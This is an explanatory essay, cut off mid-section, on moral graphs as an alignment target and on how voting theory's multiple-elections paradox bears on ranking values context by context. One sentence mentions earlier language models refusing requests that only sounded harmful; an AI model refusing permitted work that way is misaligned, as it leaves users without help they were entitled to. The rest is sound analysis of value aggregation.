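# Aggregating values context by context: moral graphs and the multiple-elections paradox

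## How a moral graph ranks values separately for each context

A moral graph is a data structure that shows which values a group of people judge wiser than others, and in which circumstances. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* as an "alignment target", something developers can turn into a numerical objective and then train an AI system to pursue. The three belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that ran its first trial with a grant from OpenAI.

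A chatbot with millions of users will receive questions that those users disagree about, such as whether to have an abortion, and its developers have to decide what the answers should take into account. One common method is to pay workers to compare pairs of answers and train the model towards the ones they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Another is to write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and have a language model grade answers against it. Klingefjord and colleagues object that outsiders cannot see which values guided the workers' comparisons, and that a constitution does not specify which principle takes priority in a given case.

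They also reject a single public vote on values. They argue that much disagreement about values comes from differences in circumstance, such as living in a city or a small town, or being single or having a family of twelve. A single tally would lose information about which value suits which circumstances. It would also favour whatever is most popular today, although people revise their values as they learn. A moral graph therefore has no overall winner and ranks values separately for each context, which is a short description of a morally relevant aspect of a situation, such as "when advising someone in distress".

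### Values cards

Klingefjord and colleagues use "value" in a narrow sense, starting from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Their example is a person looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. The person needs the restaurant to be open only so that they can have the meal, but they want it to allow for intimacy because they cherish the friendship, so only the second criterion counts as a value.

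To collect values, researchers ask people what they pay attention to when they make a choice. Each answer is called an "attentional policy". A value is a set of attentional policies that people often use together and regard as part of living well. A values card describes one value with a title, a short summary and a list of its attentional policies.

The format separates values that share a name. One person who cares about honesty attends to the limits of the methods behind a claim, another to how a listener might misread the words, and a third to whether the words feel true as they say them. All three would tick "honesty" on a survey, but they would end up with different cards.

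To write each card, a chatbot running on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, interviews a participant. It presents a scenario (here, a user's question to ChatGPT) and asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People often begin with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot then asks what good the rule protects, requests a story from the participant's life, or asks about someone they admire. Once it has enough information, it drafts a card, and the participant can ask for changes.

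One published transcript shows how far an interview can move from a participant's first answer. The scenario was a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and the participant first answered that she would be committing murder. When asked about their own decisions, the participant recalled a time in college when they thought they were pregnant and would have chosen an abortion. The interview ended with a card titled "Religious Adherence", about helping users act in line with their religious beliefs. The participant accepted the card only for fellow Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own, but the printed card does not include this condition.

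Before a card enters the graph, a language model compares it with the cards already there. If the model finds one that would direct attention to exactly the same things, the participant sees the existing card and rates how well it fits. Merging duplicate cards this way keeps the number of values far below the number of participants.

### What "wiser" means

A model can't choose between cards from the collection alone, so the graph also needs comparisons. Klingefjord and colleagues define these through wisdom. A person considers value *a* wiser than value *b* in context *c* if, once they have learned to choose by *a*, they no longer need to choose by *b* in *c*. This may happen because *a* clarifies what was important about *b* all along, an idea from Taylor, or because *a* balances *b* against other important values, which is closer to the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. Neither kind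 of comparison relies on an ultimate moral principle.

In the trial, participants compared three values for advising a parent: instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. They agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom when the issue was a child's motivation, since both serve a child's sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better. They saw no such relation between curiosity and a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between those two a shift in focus, because the person has decided that a different thing matters. The graph doesn't link values related in this way, so some pairs remain unranked.

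Formally, a moral graph is a collection of five sets, *G* = (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*):

- *S*, the scenarios: situations in which it is unclear how a language model should behave.
- *C*, the contexts: short strings of text, each naming one morally relevant aspect of a scenario.
- *U*, the users: the participants.
- *V*, the values: the cards that remain after merging.
- *E*, the edges, or links: each runs from one value to another and carries the context in which the second is wiser.

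Moral Graph Elicitation takes scenarios (*S*) and participants (*U*) as input and produces contexts (*C*), values (*V*) and edges between values (*E*). A language model writes the contexts, so whoever instructs that model has some influence over the result.

### From a scenario to a link

In the parenting scenario, a parent asks how to get a 10-year-old son to do his homework instead of spending all his time at the computer. A language model generates context strings from the scenario. Participants who pick this scenario go through the interview, and their cards go into the pool. In the background, GPT-4 groups cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other.

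For a pair of cards in such a group, GPT-4 then writes a story about a fictional person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by the other. It first names something that both values were about, then states what the person came to understand about the old value, and finally works out how each of the old attentional policies carries over to the new card. In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator realises that discipline was a way to foster achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive both more strongly.

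Other participants read the story next to the two cards and say whether the person became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. Each answer is a wisdom judgement, and if a majority agree that one value is wiser in that context, a link enters the graph. The software gives each participant three stories, selected by how closely their text resembles the participant's own card.

The story lets participants answer an unfamiliar question and learn from values they did not contribute. But everyone who judges a change reads a story that GPT-4 wrote to make that change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway participants.

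The published accounts differ on the exact test for a link. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the first report on the trial, lists four possible answers: an increase in wisdom, a decrease, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure. It also sets a stricter bar than a bare majority, since the organisers dropped a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way or if the answers were widely scattered across the four types. The formal definition in the 2024 paper treats a link as one user's judgement, but the same paper's description of the procedure requires a majority. The test matters for judging how much agreement a link represents, because a link that 51% support looks the same in the graph as one that 95% support, unless the software also keeps the vote totals.

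### From links to a winning value

Several links can lead to and from the same value, so finding the top value in each context requires a rule. Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm that Larry Page and colleagues developed in the 1990s to rank web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if other pages with high scores link to it. In a moral graph, a link passes score from the less wise value to the wiser one.

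The standard formula for the score *r* of a value *v* is

*r*(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ *r*(*u*)/*L*(*u*)

The sum runs over every value *u* that has a link to *v*. *L*(*u*) is the number of links leaving *u*, *N* is the number of values, and *d* is a damping factor, usually 0.85, which guarantees every value a small minimum score. A value with no outgoing links spreads its score evenly over all the values. Klingefjord and colleagues name the algorithm but don't give a formula, so the invented example below uses the standard version.

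Suppose one context has four values, A, B, C and D, and three links. Participants judged B wiser than A, B wiser than C, and D wiser than B. Every value starts with a score of 0.25, and the computer applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

| Value | Links received | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.125 |
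| B | 2 | 0.250 | 0.516 | 0.256 | 0.338 |
| C | 0 | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.125 |
| D | 1 | 0.250 | 0.303 | 0.540 | 0.412 |

After one round B leads, because it collects the scores of both A and C. But the score B receives then passes to D, which becomes the winning value in this context. B would have won if the organisers had simply counted links, because it has twice as many pointing to it as D does.

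Participants who compared A with B, or C with B, may never have seen D, but PageRank in effect counts their judgements towards it. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 post that set out the design, defends this with an example. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same about Carla's. The post argues that because Alice has accepted Betty's judgement on this matter, it is reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. It acknowledges a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy. It proposes an adjustable setting for how far up the chain to count support, and describes counting only direct votes as the most legitimate option.

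Passing votes along assumes that wisdom judgements are transitive, meaning that if D is wiser than B and B is wiser than A, then D is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues say their data support this for one step, but that longer chains need more research. The assumption fails in a cycle, where A is judged wiser than B, B wiser than D, and D wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles where groups are fighting over power, and suggest using personalised models or another method, such as voting, in those cases.

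The trial contains one case in which PageRank and direct votes ranked a value differently. A language model found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These participants articulated "Informed Autonomy" most often, in 22% of the conversations. As the organisers added links from more participants, this value climbed the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues read this as a sign that the method surfaces the values of people with relevant experience. This is a single value in a single scenario, but it shows that the choice of counting rule can affect how values rank with real judgements as well as invented ones.

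### The 2023 trial and what followed

Klingefjord and colleagues report only one trial, from 2023. They recruited a sample of 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online studies. Each participant picked one of three deliberately divisive questions: the one about abortion, the one about the boy and his homework, or a request to describe the weapons that the rioters of January 6 used at the US Capitol. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card.

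The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links, with one small cycle whose links the organisers ignored when computing the winners. The earlier report gives a different count: 71 candidate links had enough votes to consider, and the organisers dropped 2 of them because participants disagreed about the direction. In a follow-up survey, most participants approved of the result, and most thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

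If each of the 500 participants judged three stories, they made 1,500 wisdom judgements in total. That is an average of at most 15 per link, which is small for a graph. Some links may have received many more and others only a handful.

The Institute's 2023 report announced a second graph with 100 scenarios and participants from around the world, to be followed by a version of ChatGPT trained on the result. The 2024 paper also mentions training on "a new, larger moral graph". Later descriptions of the work emphasize synthetic data, which a language model produces in place of participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, includes a large synthetic moral graph as funded work in progress, with an open model to follow. Klingefjord's funding proposal, *Wise AI*, also gives generating synthetic data as the next step.

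In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small language model derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained on synthetic conversations. For each conversation, a chain of prompts identified attentional policies that fitted the user's situation, and the model learned to tag the parts of its answers that a value had inspired. The model's page does not mention a moral graph, and no paper accompanies it. The model draws more clearly on the idea of the values card than on the idea of ranking values by wisdom.

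In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) present Moral Graph Elicitation as an example of what they call "thick models of value", which give values and norms a definite structure instead of treating them as bare preferences or free text. They concede that these approaches are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations, so the 2023 graph remains the main evidence on how the procedure works with real people.

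### Counting by context and counting by combination

A winning value applies to one context, but a model trained on the graph would need to learn the winning values for all of them. Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated this with a conversation in which a parent says that a child does not want to take his prescribed Ritalin. At each turn, GPT-4 described the state of the conversation as a context, matched it to the contexts in the graph, and retrieved a suitable card to guide its reply, so the card changed as the conversation moved on. Over many conversations, such a model's behaviour would depend on the full list of winning values, one for each context. Voting theorists who study elections on several issues at once call a full list of outcomes a combination.

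There are two ways to measure support for a combination of values. One is to count how many participants back the winner in each context, and the other is to count how many back the whole combination. Suppose five people consider two contexts. For advising someone in distress, three favour comfort and two favour candour. For helping someone with a decision, three favour autonomy and two favour guidance. The context-by-context majority, called the "issue-wise majority" in voting theory, is therefore comfort and autonomy. The number of people who favour both could be three, if the same people form both majorities, but it could also be two or one. The totals for each context are the same in all three cases, so we can't work out from them how many people support the combination.

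A moral graph records only judgements made within individual contexts. In the trial, each participant worked on one scenario and judged three stories. Nobody was asked whether they would accept a full list of winning values, and the organisers could not have inferred the answer from so few judgements per person. One practical reason is that even ten contexts with three candidate values each allow 59,049 combinations, far too many to ask anyone about in a 15-minute session.

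Klingefjord and colleagues might reply that voting theory has little bearing on their method. They distinguish it from mechanisms that aggregate individual choices and compare it to Wikipedia, where a large group works on a shared object and ultimately approves of it. The comparison fits the interviews and the stories reasonably well. It fits the final steps less well, since a majority of participants decides whether a link exists and PageRank then adds up the links, which is a form of aggregation. These steps are still not exactly an election, because participants judge pairs of values instead of casting a vote for each context, and the PageRank winner need not be the value that a majority would choose. The voting theorists wrote about elections and referendums, and did not themselves extend their results to moral graphs.

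That extension raises two questions. Can the values that win in each context form a combination that only a minority of participants, or none, endorse? And how much do the winners depend on which contexts the graph contains and how those contexts are divided?

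## The view that each context should be settled on its own

The case for settling each context on its own starts from the claim that many disagreements about values come from differences in circumstance. If so, a value that serves a single person in a city well may serve a parent in a small town badly, and the two can disagree about it without either being mistaken.

Klingefjord and colleagues find the same pattern in social roles. People who become parents or doctors meet moral problems that no general rule settles, and they develop values to handle them, such as bedside manner and informed consent in medicine. A chatbot advises people in all these roles, so it needs equally detailed guidance. Klingefjord and colleagues blame vague principles with no clear context for some faults in the language models of the time, such as promoting diversity where it was out of place or refusing requests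 that only sounded harmful.

This reasoning also counts against converting values into vectors and averaging them, and against looking for "bridging" values that people from very different groups share. Like a simple vote, these methods lose track of which value works in which context. Markets and bargaining avoid averaging by brokering deals between a few parties, but Klingefjord and colleagues think powerful AI needs agreement on a much larger scale.

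Later work supports the warning about ignoring context. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a formal study of how to combine people's moral judgements, shows that a broad class of aggregation methods violates the weak Pareto principle, which says that if everyone thinks one option is better than another, the group's ranking must agree. It describes the result as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the pooled data. The invented figures below illustrate the basic paradox with a study in which researchers show people a chatbot's answers in two contexts and ask whether they approve.

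| Context | Comforting answers approved | Candid answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| User asks about a minor ailment | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| User is grieving | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Both contexts pooled | 51 of 100 (51%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Comforting answers do better in each context, but candid answers look far better in the pooled totals because the researchers mostly tested candour on the easier question. A developer who saw only those totals would make the chatbot candid everywhere and get worse results in both contexts.

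The argument from circumstances is weakened by using "context" in two senses. It treats facts about a participant's life, such as living in a city or a small town, as contexts, but a context in the graph describes a conversation, such as "when advising someone in distress". Two participants may disagree about how to give that advice because one lives in a city and the other in a small town. The context doesn't mention where they live, so dividing the graph by context leaves their disagreement in place, and the majority decides the link. The argument works best where the context includes the circumstance that divides people.

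The trial offers some indirect evidence on how closely values depend on the situation. In an extra step, participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and selected those they thought wise to apply. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as evidence that values carry over to new situations, but it fits poorly with their claim that values are highly contextual. This evidence is inconclusive, because the software had picked cards that resembled the participant's own, which probably reduced the differences, and because a scenario is broader than a context.

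### Where the idea of a wiser value comes from

Developers could respect differences between contexts simply by holding a separate vote in each one. Klingefjord and colleagues also want to capture how people improve their values, and they take their account of improvement from Taylor and Chang.

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor asks how reasoning could settle a moral dispute. He gives abortion as an example of a dispute that seems impossible to settle this way, because each side starts from something it finds self-evident. He thinks people give up on moral argument because they expect it to supply "criteria", considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to prove one side right. He prefers arguments that start from what the other person already cares about and clear up a confusion in it.

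He supports this with a point about science from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. There may be no neutral test for choosing between rival scientific theories, such as Aristotle's physics and Galileo's. We can still show that one is better if we can tell a convincing story in which a person who switches to it from the other understands the world better, and no equally plausible story supports the opposite switch.

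The stories in the trial, such as the one about discipline and curiosity, follow this model. But Taylor's test also requires participants to reject the reverse story. To apply the test in full, researchers would have to show them an equally well-written story about a parent who moves from curiosity to discipline. A capable language model could probably make that story persuasive too, for instance by describing a curious child who never finishes anything.

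*Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* (2000) raises the more basic objection that all the evidence from such transitions is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism, and that a person who still rejected the supposedly better view would not be irrational. If so, a link in a moral graph shows that most participants who judged a change saw it as an improvement, but not that the others were wrong.

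*All Things Considered* (Chang 2004) deals with choices in which several values matter and favor different options. Suppose a philosophy department is comparing two candidates for a job, one more original and the other clearer. If the department decides that the first is better all things considered, something must have determined how much originality counts against clarity. Chang argues that this is a "more comprehensive value", in this case philosophical talent, which has originality and clarity as parts and sets their relative importance.

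Many of these values have no name. On the day taxes are due, a person may judge that doing their taxes is better than walking in the park, although there is no word for the value by which they weigh duty, money and enjoyment against one another. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang says the same about values that combine moral and self-interested concerns. A values card could help, because it can describe such a value in detail and give it a title.

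Klingefjord and colleagues adapt this idea into the "balancing value", which shows, for example, when to put honesty before tact. Chang's view also supports their focus on context. She holds that the relative importance of two values depends on the circumstances, so we can't say in the abstract how much liberty counts against equality.

*Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* challenges Chang's defence of the theory, including her argument that rival theories give a fragmented account of these judgements. The moral graph doesn't depend on who is right, because Chang is explaining what makes such judgements possible in general, while the moral graph requires only that some conflicts have a balancing value participants can recognise.

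### Four ways of handling conflict

Klingefjord and colleagues say their process deals with an apparent conflict between values in one of four ways. They think most conflicts disappear because one side turns out to be a slogan. For example, the participant who began by calling abortion murder ended up with a card in a branch on religion. The winning value in that branch was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of conscience.

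If both sides hold genuine values, the values may apply in different contexts, and the graph can keep both. If they apply in the same context, participants may find a balancing value that each side considers wiser than its own. This value might show how to act on both of the original values at once, or it might address the underlying issue more directly than either of them.

If none of this works, the organisers leave the conflict out. The graph then contains no recommendation between the two values, and a model trained on it has to use its own discretion. Klingefjord and colleagues say they left conflicts out "about 4% of the time", but they don't specify what they counted.

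The low figure fits their view that most conflicts about values are illusory, but it could also result from how GPT-4 chose pairs. GPT-4 paired only closely related cards, so participants may rarely have judged two values in direct conflict. Leaving values unranked can also be a problem. In the parenting scenario, a parent whose question involves both a child's curiosity and a healthy family environment would get no guidance from the graph on which should come first.

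Klingefjord and colleagues also point to the participants' approval. They showed each participant their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position. In an appendix, they describe the same 89% as endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. The survey question doesn't support that stronger claim, because a person can think a ranking is fair without preferring the value at the top.

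### How separate winners might work together

Several contexts can arise in one conversation. If a user asks for advice on a difficult decision and then starts to panic, a different value applies. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the branches of the graph for one prompt "mutually support each other" rather than compete. They illustrate the switch between values with the conversation about Ritalin, in which one of them played the parent.

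The example of the panicking user shows that two values need not conflict over the same reply. For the values to support each other, each would also have to work better, or at least no worse, because the other guides a different part of the conversation. One demonstration with a researcher as the user can't establish that.

Klingefjord and colleagues also expect contexts to limit over-optimisation, in which a system pursues an objective so hard that it causes harm. A chatbot that always maximised comfort, for example, might never give anyone bad news. If comfort applied only while the user was in distress, the chatbot would not be optimising for it in the rest of the conversation. They accept that over-optimisation could still happen within a context. The protection also depends on the model detecting when the context changes. They say that language models already identify contexts well,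 but they give no figures.

Klingefjord and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion concerns social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual judgements into collective decisions. The field's best-known result, the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The economist Amartya Sen later argued that methods of social choice need a broader base of information. Klingefjord and colleagues believe they can provide it, because they collect the values underlying people's preferences, the relationships between those values, and the contexts in which they apply.

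They leave the claim unproved, saying that a full treatment is beyond the scope of their paper. The idea is reasonable, since Arrow's theorem concerns methods that use only individual rankings. But the extra information has to be relevant to the problem. Judging a combination requires knowing how the winner in one context affects the winner in another, and a moral graph doesn't contain that information.

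### What "thick models of value" keep and change

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, published in December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still rank values separately in each context. They describe the moral graph as a set of "context-sensitive value comparisons" and criticise models that give each person one ordering of outcomes across all contexts. They also keep the ideas from Taylor and Chang, so one value can improve on another by correcting an omission, and when honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person may explain when each should come first.

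Edelman and colleagues put more emphasis on new situations. They want the reasons behind values to guide decisions in contexts that nobody has yet considered. They imagine AI representatives that use moral graphs to negotiate on the public's behalf, too quickly to poll people first. A list of the values that won in familiar contexts gives such a representative little help in an unfamiliar one, unless the representative also has reasons that carry over.

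This emphasis makes the connections between values more important. Edelman and colleagues describe values as densely connected and mention the view that integrity requires both honesty and courage. They also criticise written principles for AI because we can't predict how a system will behave under principles A, B and C from its behaviour under A and B alone. A similar worry applies to winning values, because people may approve of a model's behaviour in each context and still dislike its behaviour over a whole conversation. Edelman and colleagues propose no check on the full list of winners and leave open what formal guarantees a democratic method of aggregating values could have.

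### From a good fit in each context to an acceptable whole

The argument from contexts shows that comfort can be right for a frightened patient and independence right for a patient choosing a treatment, but not that anyone would want a chatbot that combines the two. Suppose a participant judges comfort wiser for the frightened patient because she assumes the chatbot will explain the diagnosis once the patient is calm. She judges it wiser to let the patient choosing a treatment think for themselves because she assumes the chatbot has already explained the diagnosis. Both of her values win, but she would reject the resulting chatbot because it comforts a patient, then leaves them to choose a treatment on their own, and never explains the diagnosis.

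To conclude that the separate winners form an acceptable combination, we need to assume that people's judgements are separable, meaning that a person's judgement about one context does not depend on what the group decides in the others. Klingefjord and colleagues did not test this assumption in their trial.

Chang's theory does not fill the gap. She argues that a comprehensive value has a "unity" that explains how its parts relate in different situations, so a person guided by such a value could explain why comfort comes first in one conversation and candour in another. A moral graph can contain both verdicts, but different majorities may have reached them for unrelated reasons, and there may be no single value that explains both.

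Supporters of the moral graph could reply that the bad combination reveals a missing context, such as "when a patient does not yet know the diagnosis". Participants could then judge which value is wiser there, and the new winner would correct the chatbot's behaviour. This is a good reply and fits the idea that people learn as they meet new situations. But somebody first has to notice that the existing winners work badly together, and participants who judge one context at a time have no opportunity to notice this.

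## The view that the whole must be judged: winning combinations that nobody chose

Voting on several questions at once is much like judging one context at a time. Officials count each question separately, and nobody checks how many voters wanted the winning combination of answers. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) showed that fewer voters can choose this combination than any other, and possibly none.

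A ballot can be read as a vote for a whole combination of candidates. A voter who picks a Democrat for president, a Republican for senator and a Democrat for representative has voted for the combination DRD. The multiple-elections paradox occurs when the combination made up of the winners for each office receives the fewest votes of any, or ties for the fewest. The published article describes the paradox with yes-or-no propositions in a referendum, while an earlier version by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker uses candidates for office.

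Support for the whole may matter even if each part won fairly. Brams and colleagues point out that people can think of the US federal government as a single entity, and that there is then a case for letting the most popular combination win. A chatbot is also a single entity, because the same model answers the grieving user and the parent with a homework problem. The argument is weaker for an individual user, who may only ever use the model in two or three contexts, than for the developers and the public, who have to decide whether to accept the model as a whole.

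### Three voters and three participants

In the smallest example, three voters fill three offices. One votes DDR, one DRD and one RDD. The Democrat wins each office by two votes to one, so the winning combination is DDD, although nobody voted for it. Four other combinations also received no votes, so DDD ties for last place.

The example below adapts one from Brams and colleagues to moral graphs, which they did not write about. It uses three invented participants, three contexts and two values.

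| Participant | User is in distress | User faces a decision | User shares their writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Comfort | Comfort | Candour |
| Ben | Comfort | Candour | Comfort |
| Chloe | Candour | Comfort | Comfort |
| Majority | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort |

In each context, two of the three participants judge comfort wiser, so a link runs from candour to comfort. With one link between two values, the standard PageRank formula gives comfort a score of 0.65 and candour 0.35. Comfort therefore wins in every context, and a model trained on this graph would never be candid, although every participant wanted candour in at least one context.

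The participants might not notice. If the organisers asked Ana whether her value was in a fair position, as they asked people in the trial, she could sincerely say yes about two of her three judgements, because the majority agreed with her on those. The 89% approval that Klingefjord and colleagues report is therefore compatible with a full list of winners that nobody would have chosen.

The vote totals don't show whether anyone supports the whole winning combination either. If each of three contexts splits two to one, the dissenter in each could be any of the three participants, which gives 27 possible patterns. In 3 of these, the same person dissents every time and the other two support the whole combination. In 18, one person supports it, and in 6, nobody does. If all the patterns were equally likely, the chance that nobody supports it would be 22%. With ten contexts and the same splits,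 it would be about 95%.

Saari (2001), in *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole*, similarly works out which sets of ballots could produce given totals, and how likely each set is. He attributes the paradox to an unexpected loss of information, which he says also explains Simpson's paradox and Arrow's theorem. This complicates the case for treating contexts separately. Separate totals record which value suits which context, but not which judgements came from the same person. We need that information to count support for a combination.

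### Winners alone in last place

Brams and colleagues construct an election in which the winner is the only combination with no votes, because a tie for last place among five combinations may not seem very damaging. The smallest such election has 13 voters.

| Combination | Votes | Offices on which it agrees with RDD |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | 3 | 2 |
| RDR | 3 | 2 |
| RRD | 3 | 2 |
| DDR | 1 | 1 |
| DRD | 1 | 1 |
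| RRR | 1 | 1 |
| DRR | 1 | 0 |
| RDD | 0 | 3 |

The Republican wins the presidency and the Democrats win the other two offices, each by seven votes to six. The result is RDD, the pattern of divided government that the United States had most of the time from 1968 to 1992. Nine of the 13 voters voted for two of the three winners, but they fall into three equal groups that each voted against a different winner.

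Brams and colleagues stress that their example shows only that RDD is nobody's first choice, assuming that people voted sincerely, and not that most voters would prefer another combination. If each voter cares about the offices separately, RDD would beat each of the three most popular combinations, DDD, RDR and RRD, in a direct vote. Each of them differs from RDD on only one office, where RDD's candidate has the majority. RDD and DDD, for example, differ only on the presidency, where the Republican leads by seven to six.

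With four offices, the combination that wins can be the exact opposite of the one with the most votes. Brams and colleagues call this a complete-reversal paradox. Suppose that of 11 voters, two vote DDDR, two DDRD, two DRDD, two RDDD and three RRRR. The Democrats win every office by six votes to five, so DDDD wins although nobody voted for it, and its opposite, RRRR, has the most votes.

In that example, DDDD ties for last place with other combinations. With 31 voters, DDDD can be the only combination that gets no votes. This happens if the four combinations with three Ds get four votes each, the ten with one or two Ds get one each, and RRRR gets five. The Democrats then win each office by 16 to 15.

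A complete reversal is less bad than it sounds. In a moral graph, it would mean that the largest group of like-minded participants wanted candour in all four contexts and got a model that was never candid. But in the election example, eight of the 11 voters agree with DDDD on three of the four offices and with RRRR on only one. RRRR has few supporters, and comes first because they agree on every office.

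A defender of counting context by context could therefore say that votes for combinations close to the winning one matter more than votes for that exact combination. But *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) shows that the winning combination and all combinations sufficiently close to it can receive no votes.

In an invented example, ten people vote on five issues, and each supports a different set of three. There are ten such sets, and every issue appears in six of them, so all five issues pass by six votes to four. Yet everybody disagrees with two of the five results. If the issues were contexts in a moral graph, every participant would think the model followed the wrong value in 40% of them.

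### Why the paradox needs three issues

With two offices and no abstentions, the winning combination can't come last, because it always gets more votes than its opposite. For example, if the Democrats win both offices, then DD and DR together have more votes than RD and RR, and DD and RD together have more votes than DR and RR. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling what appears on both sides shows that DD has more votes than RR.

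The winning combination can still have very little support. Suppose 101 people vote, 50 for DR, 50 for RD and one for DD. The Democrats win both offices by 51 to 50, though only one voter chose DD. Brams and colleagues call this milder case, in which the winning combination comes third out of four, the two-office paradox.

Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, explains more generally why three is the critical number. He defines a paradox as a case in which every voter's ballot obeys some rule but the majority result breaks it. In one example, a budget cannot cover all three proposals. Each of three voters accepts a different pair, so the majority accepts all three.

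Grandi proves that, with an odd number of voters whose ballots all obey a rule, the majority outcome also obeys it if the rule can be split into conditions on at most two issues each. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so if the majorities on two issues together broke such a condition, that voter's own ballot would break it too. Three majorities need not share a voter, so the outcome can break a condition that involves three issues even when no ballot does.

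This partly protects moral graphs. Suppose every participant refuses to combine comfort for a user in distress with strict guidance for a user facing a decision. If everyone judges both contexts and each context has two values, majority voting can't select that pair. But it can still select a combination that everyone rejects if the conflict appears only across three contexts. Ana, Ben and Chloe all followed the rule "be candid in at least one of these contexts", yet the majority chose candor in none of them.

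The protection also disappears if a context has more than two values. Suppose four participants, A, B, C and D, rank comfort, candour and practical help in two contexts. For a user in distress, A and B put comfort first, C puts candour first and D puts practical help first. For a user facing a decision, C and D put comfort first, A puts candour first and B puts practical help first. Everyone who doesn't put comfort first puts it second. Comfort then beats each rival by three to one in both contexts, although no participant thinks it wisest in both. Those links would count as well supported by the trial's standards.

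Requiring larger majorities helps only when there are few contexts. If a share *q* of participants puts the winning value first in each of *m* contexts, the share that supports the whole combination is at least 1 − *m*(1 − *q*). With three contexts and 75% support in each, at least 25% of participants must support all three winners. With ten contexts and 90% support in each, it is still possible that no participant supports all ten winners. The stricter test in the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report, which removed links that a substantial minority wanted to reverse, would probably have removed all three links in Ana, Ben and Chloe's graph. It would help less in a graph with dozens of contexts.

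The cycles that Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century have the same structure. Three people can each rank A, B and D consistently, and majorities can still prefer A to B, B to D and D to A. If we treat the three comparisons as three issues on a ballot, the circular combination wins although no consistent voter could have chosen it. Brams and colleagues prove that every such cycle is a case of their paradox, but that with four or more alternatives the paradox can also occur without a cycle. A cycle in a moral graph could therefore arise among participants with consistent views, without the struggle over power that Klingefjord and colleagues expect to cause cycles.

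### Participants who judge only a few contexts

If voters may abstain, two offices are enough for the full paradox. Brams and colleagues give an example with 15 voters, where A means an abstention. Three people each vote DR, RD, DA and AD, and one each votes RA, AR and RR. The Democrats win both offices by six votes to five, though nobody voted DD. The two groups of six Democratic voters share no members, whereas two majorities would have to overlap if nobody abstained.

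Abstention also lowers the number of offices needed for a complete reversal from four to three. In an example with 52 voters, D wins each office by 20 to 16 although nobody voted for DDD, while RRR and the fully blank ballot tie for the most votes, with five each.

Missing judgements are normal in a moral graph. A participant in the trial who judged three of the 100 links left the other 97 blank, so nobody could have endorsed the complete list of winners, even if they agreed with it. Brams and colleagues caution that an abstention is not necessarily a vote against the winner. Likewise, finding no supporters for the complete list would not be evidence that anyone objected to it, because the organisers asked each person about so few links.

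The data have large gaps even for pairs of links. Three judgements per person cover three pairs, so 500 participants could cover at most 1,500 pairs. A graph with 100 links has 4,950 pairs, so for at least 3,450 of them, or about 70%, no participant judged both links. In most cases, then, the data can't show whether the people who supported one winner would also support another, and in the rest the evidence usually comes from very few people.

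Blanks are also a worse problem for the moral graph than for an election, because voters decide when to abstain. Participants in the trial could answer "not sure", but most blanks came from the software, which showed people stories about values similar to their own. The people who judged a link about faith may therefore have differed systematically from those who judged a link about medical information.

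Suppose 60% of participants favour the winner in each of two contexts. If the same people judged both, at least 20% must favour both winners. If a different group judged each context, that minimum falls to zero, because everyone who favoured one winner might have rejected the other if asked. Recruiting a representative sample doesn't solve this unless the people who judge each context are also representative.

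### Direct and indirect support

Brams and colleagues explain how a combination can win without supporters by dividing its support into two parts. For three offices, they pair each combination with its opposite and take the difference in votes, writing *n*(DDD) for the number of people who voted DDD:

- *n*₀ = *n*(DDD) − *n*(RRR)
- *n*₁ = *n*(DDR) − *n*(RRD)
- *n*₂ = *n*(DRD) − *n*(RDR)
- *n*₃ = *n*(RDD) − *n*(DRR)

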